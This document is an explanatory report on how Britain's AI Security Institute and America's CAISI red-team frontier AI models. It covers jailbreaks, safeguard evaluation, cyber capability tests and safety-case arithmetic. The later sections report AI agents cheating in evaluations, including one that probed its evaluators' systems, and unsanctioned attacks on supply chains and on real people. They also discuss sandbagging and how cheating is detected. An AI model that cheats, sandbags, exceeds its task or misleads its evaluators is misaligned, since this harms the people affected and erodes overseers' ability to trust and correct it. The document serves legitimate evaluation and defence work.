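# How government bodies red-team frontier AI models: the AI Security Institute, NIST and the use of their findings

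## Which public bodies test AI models, and what red-teaming means

Red-teaming means testing a system by playing the attacker, to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. Several governments now red-team AI models. The two public bodies best known for it are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a small American centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in late 2026.

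The companies that build frontier models also test them, but AISI's October 2024 essay *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives several reasons for governments to test them too. An outside evaluator can check a company's claims without a conflict of interest and may find weaknesses the company missed. A government evaluator can also use sensitive information about national security threats, which a company would rarely have.

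### The basic terms

Suppose an online bookshop uses a frontier model to answer customers' questions on its website, and wants to stop it from giving away the endings of detective novels. The protections against this are called safeguards. One may be the model's training, if the developer has trained it to refuse when a customer asks who the murderer is. Another may be a classifier, a separate model that reads each question and answer and blocks those that would reveal an ending. The shop can also ban the accounts of customers who keep trying.

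A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it is meant to refuse, such as getting the bookshop assistant to name the murderer in a detective novel. Many jailbreaks are narrow, and one that works for a particular novel may fail for the next. A universal jailbreak works across a range of forbidden requests to the same model, so it would get the assistant to reveal the endings of most of the shop's detective novels. Testers worry more about universal jailbreaks because someone who has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each question.

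The shop could also connect the assistant to its stock list, ordering system and e-mail, so that it can restock the shelves by itself in a dozen steps. The assistant would then be an agent, which is an AI model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. Its errors would have direct effects, such as a wrong order or a message to the wrong customer.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to get an AI model to do something it is supposed to refuse. For example, a shop owner might pay a few clever people to spend a week trying to get the shop's AI assistant to reveal the endings of murder mysteries. Government testers do much the same, but they try to get the model to help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack.

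### From war games to language models

The term "red-teaming" comes from military exercises in which some officers play the enemy and try to defeat their own side's plans. The enemy's colour was red in American exercises during the Cold War. The term and the practice later spread to computer security, where organisations hire specialists to break into their networks and then repair the holes the specialists find.

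Language models are harder to test this way than networks. A specialist who breaks into ordinary software can usually repeat the break-in exactly, and a programmer can usually find the faulty code and correct it. A language model accepts any text, so testers cannot try every possible input. The same input can also give different outputs, because the model normally picks each next piece of text partly by chance. The bookshop's assistant might refuse a question nine times and answer it the tenth. Developers control the amount of chance with a setting called temperature, which AISI's essay describes as a balance between predictable and diverse outputs.

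If an attack succeeds with probability *p* at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt has about a 63 per cent chance of working at least once in 100 attempts, and a chance above 99 per cent in 500. A tester therefore learns very little from one refusal, and an attacker can keep trying until somebody closes the account.

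Open-ended questions are also harder to score than multiple-choice questions, which a machine can mark easily, but AISI found that they give a much fuller picture of a model. Experts write a marking scheme, a second language model applies it, and the testers check that model's marks against marks from people.

In 2024, AISI used "expert red teaming" more narrowly than usual, to mean just one of its testing methods. Specialists in a field either work through the fixed steps of a scenario with the model or start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets. This gives depth, but it is slow, and AISI admitted that its experts usually tested each scenario only once, which is a real limitation given the arithmetic above. Automated tests are much broader, though AISI warned against drawing strong claims from them alone. At the time, it planned to begin with automated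 tests lasting a few days, add one or two weeks of manual work if the results were worrying, and keep full expert red-teaming, which can take several weeks, for the most serious cases.

### Evaluators, standards bodies and regulators

Public bodies in this field do three different jobs. An evaluator tests models and reports what it finds. A standards body sets out how to test, so that results from different evaluators can be compared. A regulator has the legal power to demand information, order changes or impose fines.

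One agency can do more than one of these jobs. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, draws a comparison with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and then sets national safety standards. No agency in Britain or the United States does all three for frontier models.

AISI is a government evaluator, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. A good result from AISI also does not amount to official approval. In its 2024 essay, AISI judged the science too young for any evaluator to certify a system as safe.

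AISI's role may be widening. At the start of December 2026, the Prime Minister's office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. AISI would then be helping to write the standards as well as testing models against them, which would make it partly a standards body, though still not a regulator.

The American centre, best known as CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), is also mainly an evaluator. According to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The page also lists helping to draft guidelines and voluntary standards, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"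 by foreign governments, among its tasks. That last task gives CAISI a national interest to represent, which matters when interpreting its findings on foreign models.

Government evaluators can develop tests with private companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI. The government chose the subject. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of government relations, told FedScoop that analysing the results and deciding on policy must remain the government's work.

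The rest of NIST is a standards body in the sense used here, although it also does research and testing. *Super intelligence* (2017, revised September 2026), NIST's topic page on AI, lists research, testing, guidelines and standards. NIST does not make the final decision on the standards it helps to write. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* explains that one group in NIST's consortium of outside organisations prepares "zero drafts" of testing standards, which then enter a standardisation process led by the private sector. Companies can legally ignore the resulting standards unless another rule makes them binding.

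The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the regulator among these bodies. It supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act and has legal powers to demand information and access.

In November 2026 New York launched an AI testing programme at a research centre at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists due to take part. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* calls it the first state-run programme of this kind in the United States. Engadget notes a likely gap, because the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which leaves out unreleased models.

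### How the bodies got their names

Britain set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, around the time it hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. By October 2024 the institute had reported results for four large language models and tested several systems before their release. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech.

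The institute's work seems to have changed less than the announcement suggested. Chemical and biological misuse and cyberattacks were already among its priorities in 2024, and it continued to research how models affect people after the announcement. AISI's publication list includes studies of chatbots and voters from September 2025, persuasion from December 2025 and flattery by models from April 2026.

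At almost the same time, in November 2023, the Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute and placed it within NIST. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and by the end of that year they had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

The Trump administration has since renamed the American body twice. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His department, in a statement quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". It promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, but also that AI systems would remain secure to national security standards. Carvao (2025), writing the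 next day, found this language somewhat contradictory and read the change as a move from safety towards secure innovation. The centre nevertheless continued to test models for dangerous capabilities.

The later change came instead from the President's executive order of 29 September 2026, which made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order keeps the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence for the new term, at least for now (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). By 12 October, a Reuters report carried by CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, was calling the centre CAISSI, for Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

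This second renaming seems to have changed little besides vocabulary. The centre's current tasks closely match those reported in 2025 by SSTI, an American organisation that covers innovation policy, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISI is still the most convenient name, because the centre published its best-known assessments under it.

Other AI bodies also dropped "safety" from their names in the same period. NIST removed the word from its consortium's name about a year after the institute became CAISI. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the change as part of a continuing shift under President Trump. The national institutes' joint forum, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science by February 2026. Its ten members are Australia,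 Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The Network's new name fits its work, since its members compare testing methods. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that they completed their first joint guidance in July 2026. Safety remains a goal for some governments, though. Canada, Singapore and Australia still call their institutes AI safety institutes, and Downing Street's announcement of December 2026 put "AI safety" at the top of Britain's agenda for its G20 presidency.

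### What a test can ask

An adversarial test can measure what a model is able to do, how well its safeguards hold, or what it does without being asked. Press accounts often fail to distinguish these, and a result on one may not be evidence about the others.

A capability test measures the best performance testers can get from a model, often with its safeguards off. For the bookshop, testers would remove the ban on spoilers and see whether the model can identify the murderer from the first half of an unpublished novel. AISI ran a test of this type on two OpenAI models late in 2026. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), both completed an attack on a fictional company's simulated network. AISI called the result a lower bound on the models' abilities. But the network had no human defenders, so the result does not show that the same attack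 would succeed against a company that was monitoring its network.

A safeguard test measures how much effort it takes to get past a model's protections. The result is most useful as an amount, such as hours of skilled work, because "somebody broke it" could mean an afternoon of casual attempts or months of research. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That finding is about the protections and does not measure how much harm the answers behind them could do.

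In a conduct test, the testers give an agent an ordinary, harmless job and watch whether it takes harmful actions on its own. For example, the bookshop's owner might ask for ten copies of a novel, and the agent might break into the publisher's computers to get them sooner. AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Safeguards against misuse may do little to prevent such actions, because many look for a malicious request and there is none.

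Some tests provide evidence about both capability and safeguards. On DualChem, the best models answered about 67 per cent of the chemistry questions correctly, according to FedScoop, which is a measure of capability. Scale also found that models mostly answered even when they had recognised a possible harmful use. That is evidence about safeguards, but it does not measure how hard they are to break, because the models were asked plain questions rather than attacked.

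How much the capability and safeguard tests each matter depends on how the model is released. If a company runs the model on its own computers, strong safeguards can keep most users from using a dangerous capability. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Its users can remove many of the safeguards, so the capability test matters most.

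## Capability tests: what a model can do with its safeguards off

When a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, a tester can't tell whether it could have helped. Capability testers want to find that out, so they remove as many safeguards as they can. Developers let AISI, as a trusted testing partner, switch off their cyber classifiers for this purpose.

Safeguards that hold today may also fail later. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says the institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. If someone jailbreaks a model after its release or steals its parameters, a capability test run with the safeguards off is the best available estimate of what the attacker has gained.

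Safeguards can be removed to varying degrees. Switching off a classifier doesn't undo the model's safety training, so the model may still refuse halfway through a task. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test transcripts in which the institute found refusals and faulty use of tools. A tester who counts these as failures of ability will underestimate what the model can do.

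AISI also gives models access to the open internet in some cyber tests, because a capable human attacker would have it. This access makes the tests more dangerous, and in July 2026 agents in one such test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

### From a threat to a score

A capability test starts from a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, what resources they have and what they would want from the AI model. In AISI's simulated network attacks, the imagined attacker already has access to a company's network and directs an agent to take it over, so these tests measure what happens after a break-in but not how hard it would be to break in.

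The testers then need tasks that stand in for the real crime. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". AISI sorts these tasks by difficulty, up to an expert level that no model could manage before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of attempts at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Because each of these tasks tests a narrow skill and a real attack needs many skills in sequence, AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent must carry out a long attack from beginning to end.

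A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the tasks are for people. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed human experts on over a third of its narrow cyber tasks and used experts' estimates for the others. From these times it calculates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given probability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80 per cent chance of completing tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. This estimate applies to AISI's own set of tasks, and the model might do better or worse on other work of the same length.

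METR (2026), a non-profit that measures time horizons for software work, argues that comparing models with people helps testers generalise their results to entirely new tasks. It also expects many such comparisons to lose their value as models become very good. AISI already has little human baseline data for its hardest tasks. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and there are few timed human attempts at those.

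Next, the testers usually connect the model to a scaffold, which is ordinary software that lets it run commands, use tools and track its progress. They also set a computing budget, usually a maximum number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A long task can use millions of tokens because the model repeatedly rereads its earlier work, which counts towards the budget.

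The testers run each task several times because a model's output varies by chance. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study of computing budgets, counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five runs. This rule excludes most lucky successes, but it also excludes a task that a model solves one time in five, and that success rate might be enough for a patient attacker.

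Scoring a capture-the-flag task is easy, since the model either produces the flag or doesn't. For a long attack, testers can also count the intermediate steps the model completes, so a model that gets halfway scores higher than one that fails at the start.

### "The Last Ones"

AISI's best-known cyber range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. The agent has to work across several computers and parts of the network, and an early mistake can stop it from reaching later steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours of work to complete the attack.

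In April 2026 AISI published results from ten runs of each leading model, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens per run. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and never finished the attack. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. AISI reported this as the first complete solution by any model.

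Those runs were more uneven than the average suggests. The three complete runs account for 96 of about 220 total steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 each, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was much better at finishing the attack, but its unsuccessful runs got about as far as the older model's.

Anthropic later gave AISI a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 runs. Cooling Tower includes industrial equipment, but the earlier version had become stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so AISI had learned little from that failure about its skill with industrial systems. AISI concluded that its estimates can change noticeably with a later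 version of the same model, even without a new product release.

Ten runs are a small sample. If the runs are independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7 to 65 per cent for 3 successes in 10, and about 26 to 88 per cent for 6 in 10. These ranges overlap so much that the scores on "The Last Ones" alone are weak evidence that the newer version was better, but the result on Cooling Tower strengthens the case.

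Three complete runs show that the model can carry out the whole attack without human help. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once somebody has given it access. An attacker wouldn't need a high success rate against such a target. If each run had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, five runs would give about an 83 per cent chance of at least one success.

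That calculation doesn't carry over to a defended network. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders and lacks security tools that companies often use, and the agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. On a monitored network, staff might respond to a failed first attempt by closing the attacker's way in, which could prevent a second. The agent might also have to work more slowly to avoid notice, and the range doesn't test whether it can. The result is therefore a lower bound on what Mythos Preview can do to an undefended network, but it gives no bound, lower or upper, for a well-defended one. AISI said it could not be sure either way, and planned new ranges with monitoring and real-time incident response.

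### Why a result can be too low

A small computing budget is probably the most common reason a model scores lower than it should. Testers limit tokens to save money and to treat models equally. Older models usually got stuck early, so a larger budget made little difference, but this began to change with the models of late 2025. AISI and the security company Irregular gave newer models 10 to 50 times the usual budgets and found that they used the extra tokens productively. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

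AISI found that success grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. The size of that gain depends on the model and the tasks. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, a gain of between 5 and 6 points per doubling. This pattern can't continue indefinitely, because success rates can't exceed 100 per cent, but within the range AISI tested, a low score could simply mean that the testers had stopped the model early.

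A fixed token limit cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, compared 78 of the institute's cyber tasks with 211 of METR's software tasks and found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person needs. No model completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14, so the choice of limit also affects estimates of how quickly cyber ability is growing.

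An attacker can afford such budgets. AISI paid about $10 on average for a run with a limit of 50 million tokens, and never more than $60. An evaluator spends more because it runs many tasks several times each. At $10 a run, five runs of each of the 71 capture-the-flag tasks that McFadyen and colleagues used would cost about $3,550 per model, still a small sum for a government.

Extra computing helps more on some tasks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues studied 12 models on seven sets of tasks, although not every model took every set. On FrontierMath, which contains very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software repair, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points. On HealthBench, which uses medical conversations, raising the budget above the usual level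 hardly improved performance. AISI thinks that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it works.

A curve that has stopped rising can also be hard to interpret. On "The Last Ones", the scores of both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Mythos Preview levelled off before the budget ran out. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, whereas Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

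AISI now tests models at several limits on computing and argues that evaluators should report a curve of performance against the amount of computing used. A curve is clearly better than a single figure, especially for comparing models, as in AISI and CAISI's joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. But AISI has sensibly kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens for tracking progress over time, because without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their time horizons. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI can't tell from those tasks how much more the model can do.

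A weak scaffold can also hold a model back. AISI compared models in a basic scaffold with models in the best scaffolds outside developers had built, using a public set of software problems. In late 2024 the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent. The gap narrowed in AISI's later tests, but AISI couldn't say why. It still measures its cyber time horizons with a simple scaffold, so an attacker with a better one might get more from the same model.

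A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and this could make a dangerous model appear harmless to government testers. AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when testers told them to, but as of December 2025 it had no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously. That finding covers models released up to October 2025, and newer ones may differ. It also depends on how well the available methods detect sandbagging. AISI has evaluated ten such methods in an "auditing game", an exercise in which testers try to identify models that are hiding their ability.

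### Why a result can be too high

A model can also score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported attempts to cheat in all its cyber capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. The term doesn't imply an intent to deceive. For example, a model asked to deduce the murderer from the first half of a novel would be cheating if it looked up the ending online.

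The study covered three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview), CyberScoop reported. All five tried to cheat in some runs, unprompted. GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked computers that weren't the target or probed the testing software for the answer. AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and suspects that training details matter more than ability.

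In the most striking case, AISI had accidentally set up a task that was impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI said it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

To detect cheating across many runs, AISI had a second language model read the record of each one, including the tested model's reasoning and actions. The researchers improved this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and checked it against examples of cheating that people had found. The monitor can still miss cases, so AISI treats the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds. Simpler methods, such as asking the models about their conduct or reading their reasoning, worked badly. When asked, the models didn't reliably admit to cheating,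 and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often contained nothing about the cheating, though sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

These attempts would inflate a score only if they succeeded and nobody noticed. AISI says that its staff read the transcripts behind all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model cheated successfully in them. This is reassuring, but the check depends on people spotting the cheating, which AISI expects to become harder as models improve. Cheating has already significantly affected at least one outside evaluation, METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

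A generous test procedure can raise scores too. In one version of their experiment, McFadyen and colleagues told the model after each answer whether it was right, and let it keep trying. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, further attempts added about 25 percentage points with this feedback and about 9 without it. Hackers often get similar feedback because they can see whether a break-in worked. Someone asking a model a chemistry question usually doesn't, so a score obtained with feedback would exaggerate how useful the model is to that person.

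### Chemistry and biology

Testers can't safely ask a model to make a weapon and see whether it works, so tests in chemistry and biology rely more on written answers. AISI has a private set of more than 280 open-ended questions for each subject, on topics such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 per cent on the biology questions and 48 per cent on the chemistry questions. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024. By 2025 the best model scored about 60 per cent higher than they did, which works out at roughly 61 per cent of the available marks.

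AISI also asks models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. It marks each protocol out of 10, and a score below 5 means something essential is missing. Models began to produce workable protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed a selection of them in a laboratory. Other biology tasks proved harder. In one design task, for example, models could find genetic sequences online but struggled to complete the whole design.

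The most direct evidence about misuse comes from uplift studies, in which researchers compare people who use a model with people who don't. In one of these, AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol for a virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those with frontier models as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, the success rate in the other group would have been about 54 per cent. The study is strong evidence that models help beginners write protocols, but a successful experiment takes more than a feasible protocol.

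CAISI's main contribution here is DualChem, a set of questions that Scale AI published in October 2026 under a research agreement with the centre. The questions cover knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to synthesise a protein, and exclude openly malicious requests. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly.

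Scale kept the questions private because models can learn the answers to widely available tests during training, which can also inflate their scores. Keeping the questions private makes the scores more trustworthy but harder for outsiders to check. FedScoop reported no score for human chemists, so it is difficult to say whether the best models' 67 per cent is impressive or worrying.

Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, told FedScoop that the company wanted to study how much a novice gains from using a model. DualChem provides only indirect evidence of that, because it measures how accurate the model's answers are, not what a novice does with them. Sehwag's team expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern.

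## Safeguard tests: how hard the protections are to break

DualChem used plain questions. A model that refuses a plain question may still answer it if someone works to get around the refusal, so safeguard testers leave the model's protections on and try to get answers that the developer's rules forbid.

AISI's red team learns little from a single forbidden answer, so it looks for universal jailbreaks that could take a user through a whole harmful project, with accurate answers at every stage. It has done this with most of the leading companies. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk to other researchers, that outsiders struggle to follow how secure the models are because posts on social media make jailbreaking look very easy and some companies' papers make it look very hard.

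### AISI's five steps

In February 2025 AISI published *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which sets out a voluntary five-step procedure for developers. AISI based it on its own tests of models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and consulted several developers. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template for developers to fill in.

The developer begins by stating what the safeguards must achieve. A company's usage policy might forbid customers from using the model for cyberattacks. AISI would have the company turn that rule for customers into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use, which testers can then check. The developer should also say which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about those attackers, because safeguards that stop a teenager may not stop a foreign intelligence service.

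Next, the developer describes its safeguards, which AISI sorts into three kinds. System safeguards limit what a user can get out of the model, access safeguards keep dangerous users away from it, and maintenance safeguards keep the others working over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is one example of such a description. OpenAI's system safeguards against cyber misuse include training the model to refuse and a two-stage monitor, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity and a slower model then decides whether a reply is too dangerous to show. Its access safeguards include suspending accounts and reserving the most sensitive uses for customers who have passed identity checks.

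The third step is to gather evidence. Developers can red-team the safeguards, run a fixed set of harmful requests through the model, or have another AI system generate attacks. Developers can test the safeguards together or one at a time. AISI wants third parties either to collect the evidence or to assess what the developer has collected.

People keep inventing jailbreaks after a model's release, so the developer also needs a plan for retesting. AISI's work with OpenAI on biological misuse follows this pattern. OpenAI says the work began in May 2025, covered ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and continues without being tied to any one launch.

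Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan for retesting are good enough. AISI asks for a written justification, which outsiders can criticise, and would like developers to publish a version with the sensitive parts removed.

The procedure's weakness is that it has no pass mark. A company could follow all five steps, learn that an expert needs seven hours to break its safeguards, and still not know whether seven hours is enough. AISI recognised this, and in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (May 2025) it asked what testers should measure and what result would justify releasing a model, and offered a worked example as one possible answer.

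### From hours of attack to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Three of its six authors worked at AISI. The case is written for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant, without safeguards, could help a beginner cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that, with safeguards, the assistant keeps expected harm below a fixed limit, perhaps set in deaths or in money per year.

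The attacker in this case is a lone novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, so the argument doesn't cover governments or well-funded criminal groups. Only projects of more than two weeks count as attempts.

To measure the safeguards, experts on the threat first compile a set of requests that such a novice would need answered. Red-teamers then try to get the answers, using any order and wording. Each answer gets a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. Each red-teamer's results form a curve relating the hours spent evading the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. The developer then combines the curves and extends them to longer times.

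The curves are only useful if the red team tries hard, and Clymer and colleagues describe how to ensure that. The developer hires people with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them a bonus for success and drops those who do much worse than the rest. None of them may own shares in the company, since a shareholder would gain from a launch and might not look hard for reasons to delay it. They get at least the information and resources that a novice would have, including any jailbreaks that others have put up for sale.

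Account bans are tested separately, because red-teamers who kept getting banned would spend much of their time opening new accounts instead of testing the other safeguards. In the main test they keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have lost one and adds a time penalty. Another team works out the size of that penalty by trying to get round the developer's identity checks. Experts estimate the effect of illegal methods, which the team can't try.

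The safety case then needs to turn hours into harm. Let *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*t*) be the chance that an attempt succeeds after *t* days of work with an unprotected assistant. If the attacker makes *Q* useful requests a day, then *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Safeguards add *E*(*r*), the total time spent on getting past them for those *r* requests, which varies from one attacker to another. The chance of success with the protected assistant, *p*<sub>post</sub>, then follows from

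*p*<sub>post</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*r*/*Q*).

In other words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. How much the delay helps depends on how long attackers are prepared to carry on. Let *f*(*t*) be the distribution of the time they will invest, *a* the number of attempts a year and *D* the average damage from a successful one. The expected harm per year is

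*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The developer calculates *R* for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the protected assistant. The developer then compares the difference, which is the harm the assistant adds, with its limit.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 novices a year make an attempt, that an attempt takes 30 days with an unprotected assistant, and that anyone who finishes has a 10 per cent chance of success. If 40 of the 100 would carry on for 30 days, the expected number of successes is 4 a year. If safeguards add 60 days and only 5 people would carry on for 90 days, expected successes fall to 0.5 a year. If novices without any assistant would manage 0.2 a year, the assistant adds 3.8 successes a year without safeguards and 0.3 with them.

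A universal jailbreak changes this calculation. If it takes 7 hours to find and then works on every request, the safeguards add only 7 hours to a 30-day project. Almost all of the 40 persistent novices would still finish, and expected successes would stay close to 4. The developer would then have to hope that novices need far longer than 7 hours, that bans slow them down, or that it can fix the flaw before they finish.

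Clymer and colleagues simulated something like the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears and the safeguards stop working altogether. With their example settings, risk took three months to rise above the limit, because attackers had long projects to complete. A developer that improved its safeguards or restricted access within a month would therefore have acted in time. But the month is arbitrary, as they say, and so are the settings. They also concede that the argument is hard to make for harms that take few requests or little time, which may well include some cyberattacks.

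They admit that some of the model's other assumptions are partly false, such as that attempts are independent and that an assistant affects risk only through the time it saves. But they argue that a developer can choose the model's numbers so as to overestimate the risk. The simulation also assumes that a newly released jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt. This seems doubtful, because a widely known jailbreak might attract people who would never have looked for one.

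The safety case's estimates are a larger problem than its equations. It relies on experts to estimate, for example, how many novices would try to cause a disaster and how many weeks they would spend on it, and for several of its claims "expert assessment" is the only evidence. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they warn that an overly cautious evaluation may "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly. The safety case is still better than an unexplained verdict that the safeguards are adequate, because critics can see which numbers to dispute.

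### What AISI had found by the end of 2025

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 states that AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbreaks worked reliably, and the answers they produced were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The best-known result comes from AISI's attacks on two leading systems, released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. For the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. The later system took more than 7 hours and required a new universal jailbreak. AISI reports this as an increase of about 40 times, and expects that a novice would need far longer.

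AISI credits the improvement to layers of protection that several companies had added. These include new training methods such as OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, real-time monitoring of conversations with tools such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and more effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

Progress elsewhere was much less even. Some recent models could be broken with simple jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours. Davies roughly estimated the time needed at 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and 5 hours for others. AISI attributes these differences mainly to how much a company spends on building and testing its defences, and to which of its systems it gives the strongest defences.

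The kind of request matters even more. Davies described a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies design some classifiers to block only one type of misuse. A subject is also easier to block if hardly anyone has a harmless reason to ask about it, because a strict classifier then annoys few legitimate users. AISI found that even within one type of misuse, models sometimes answered a malicious request without a jailbreak.

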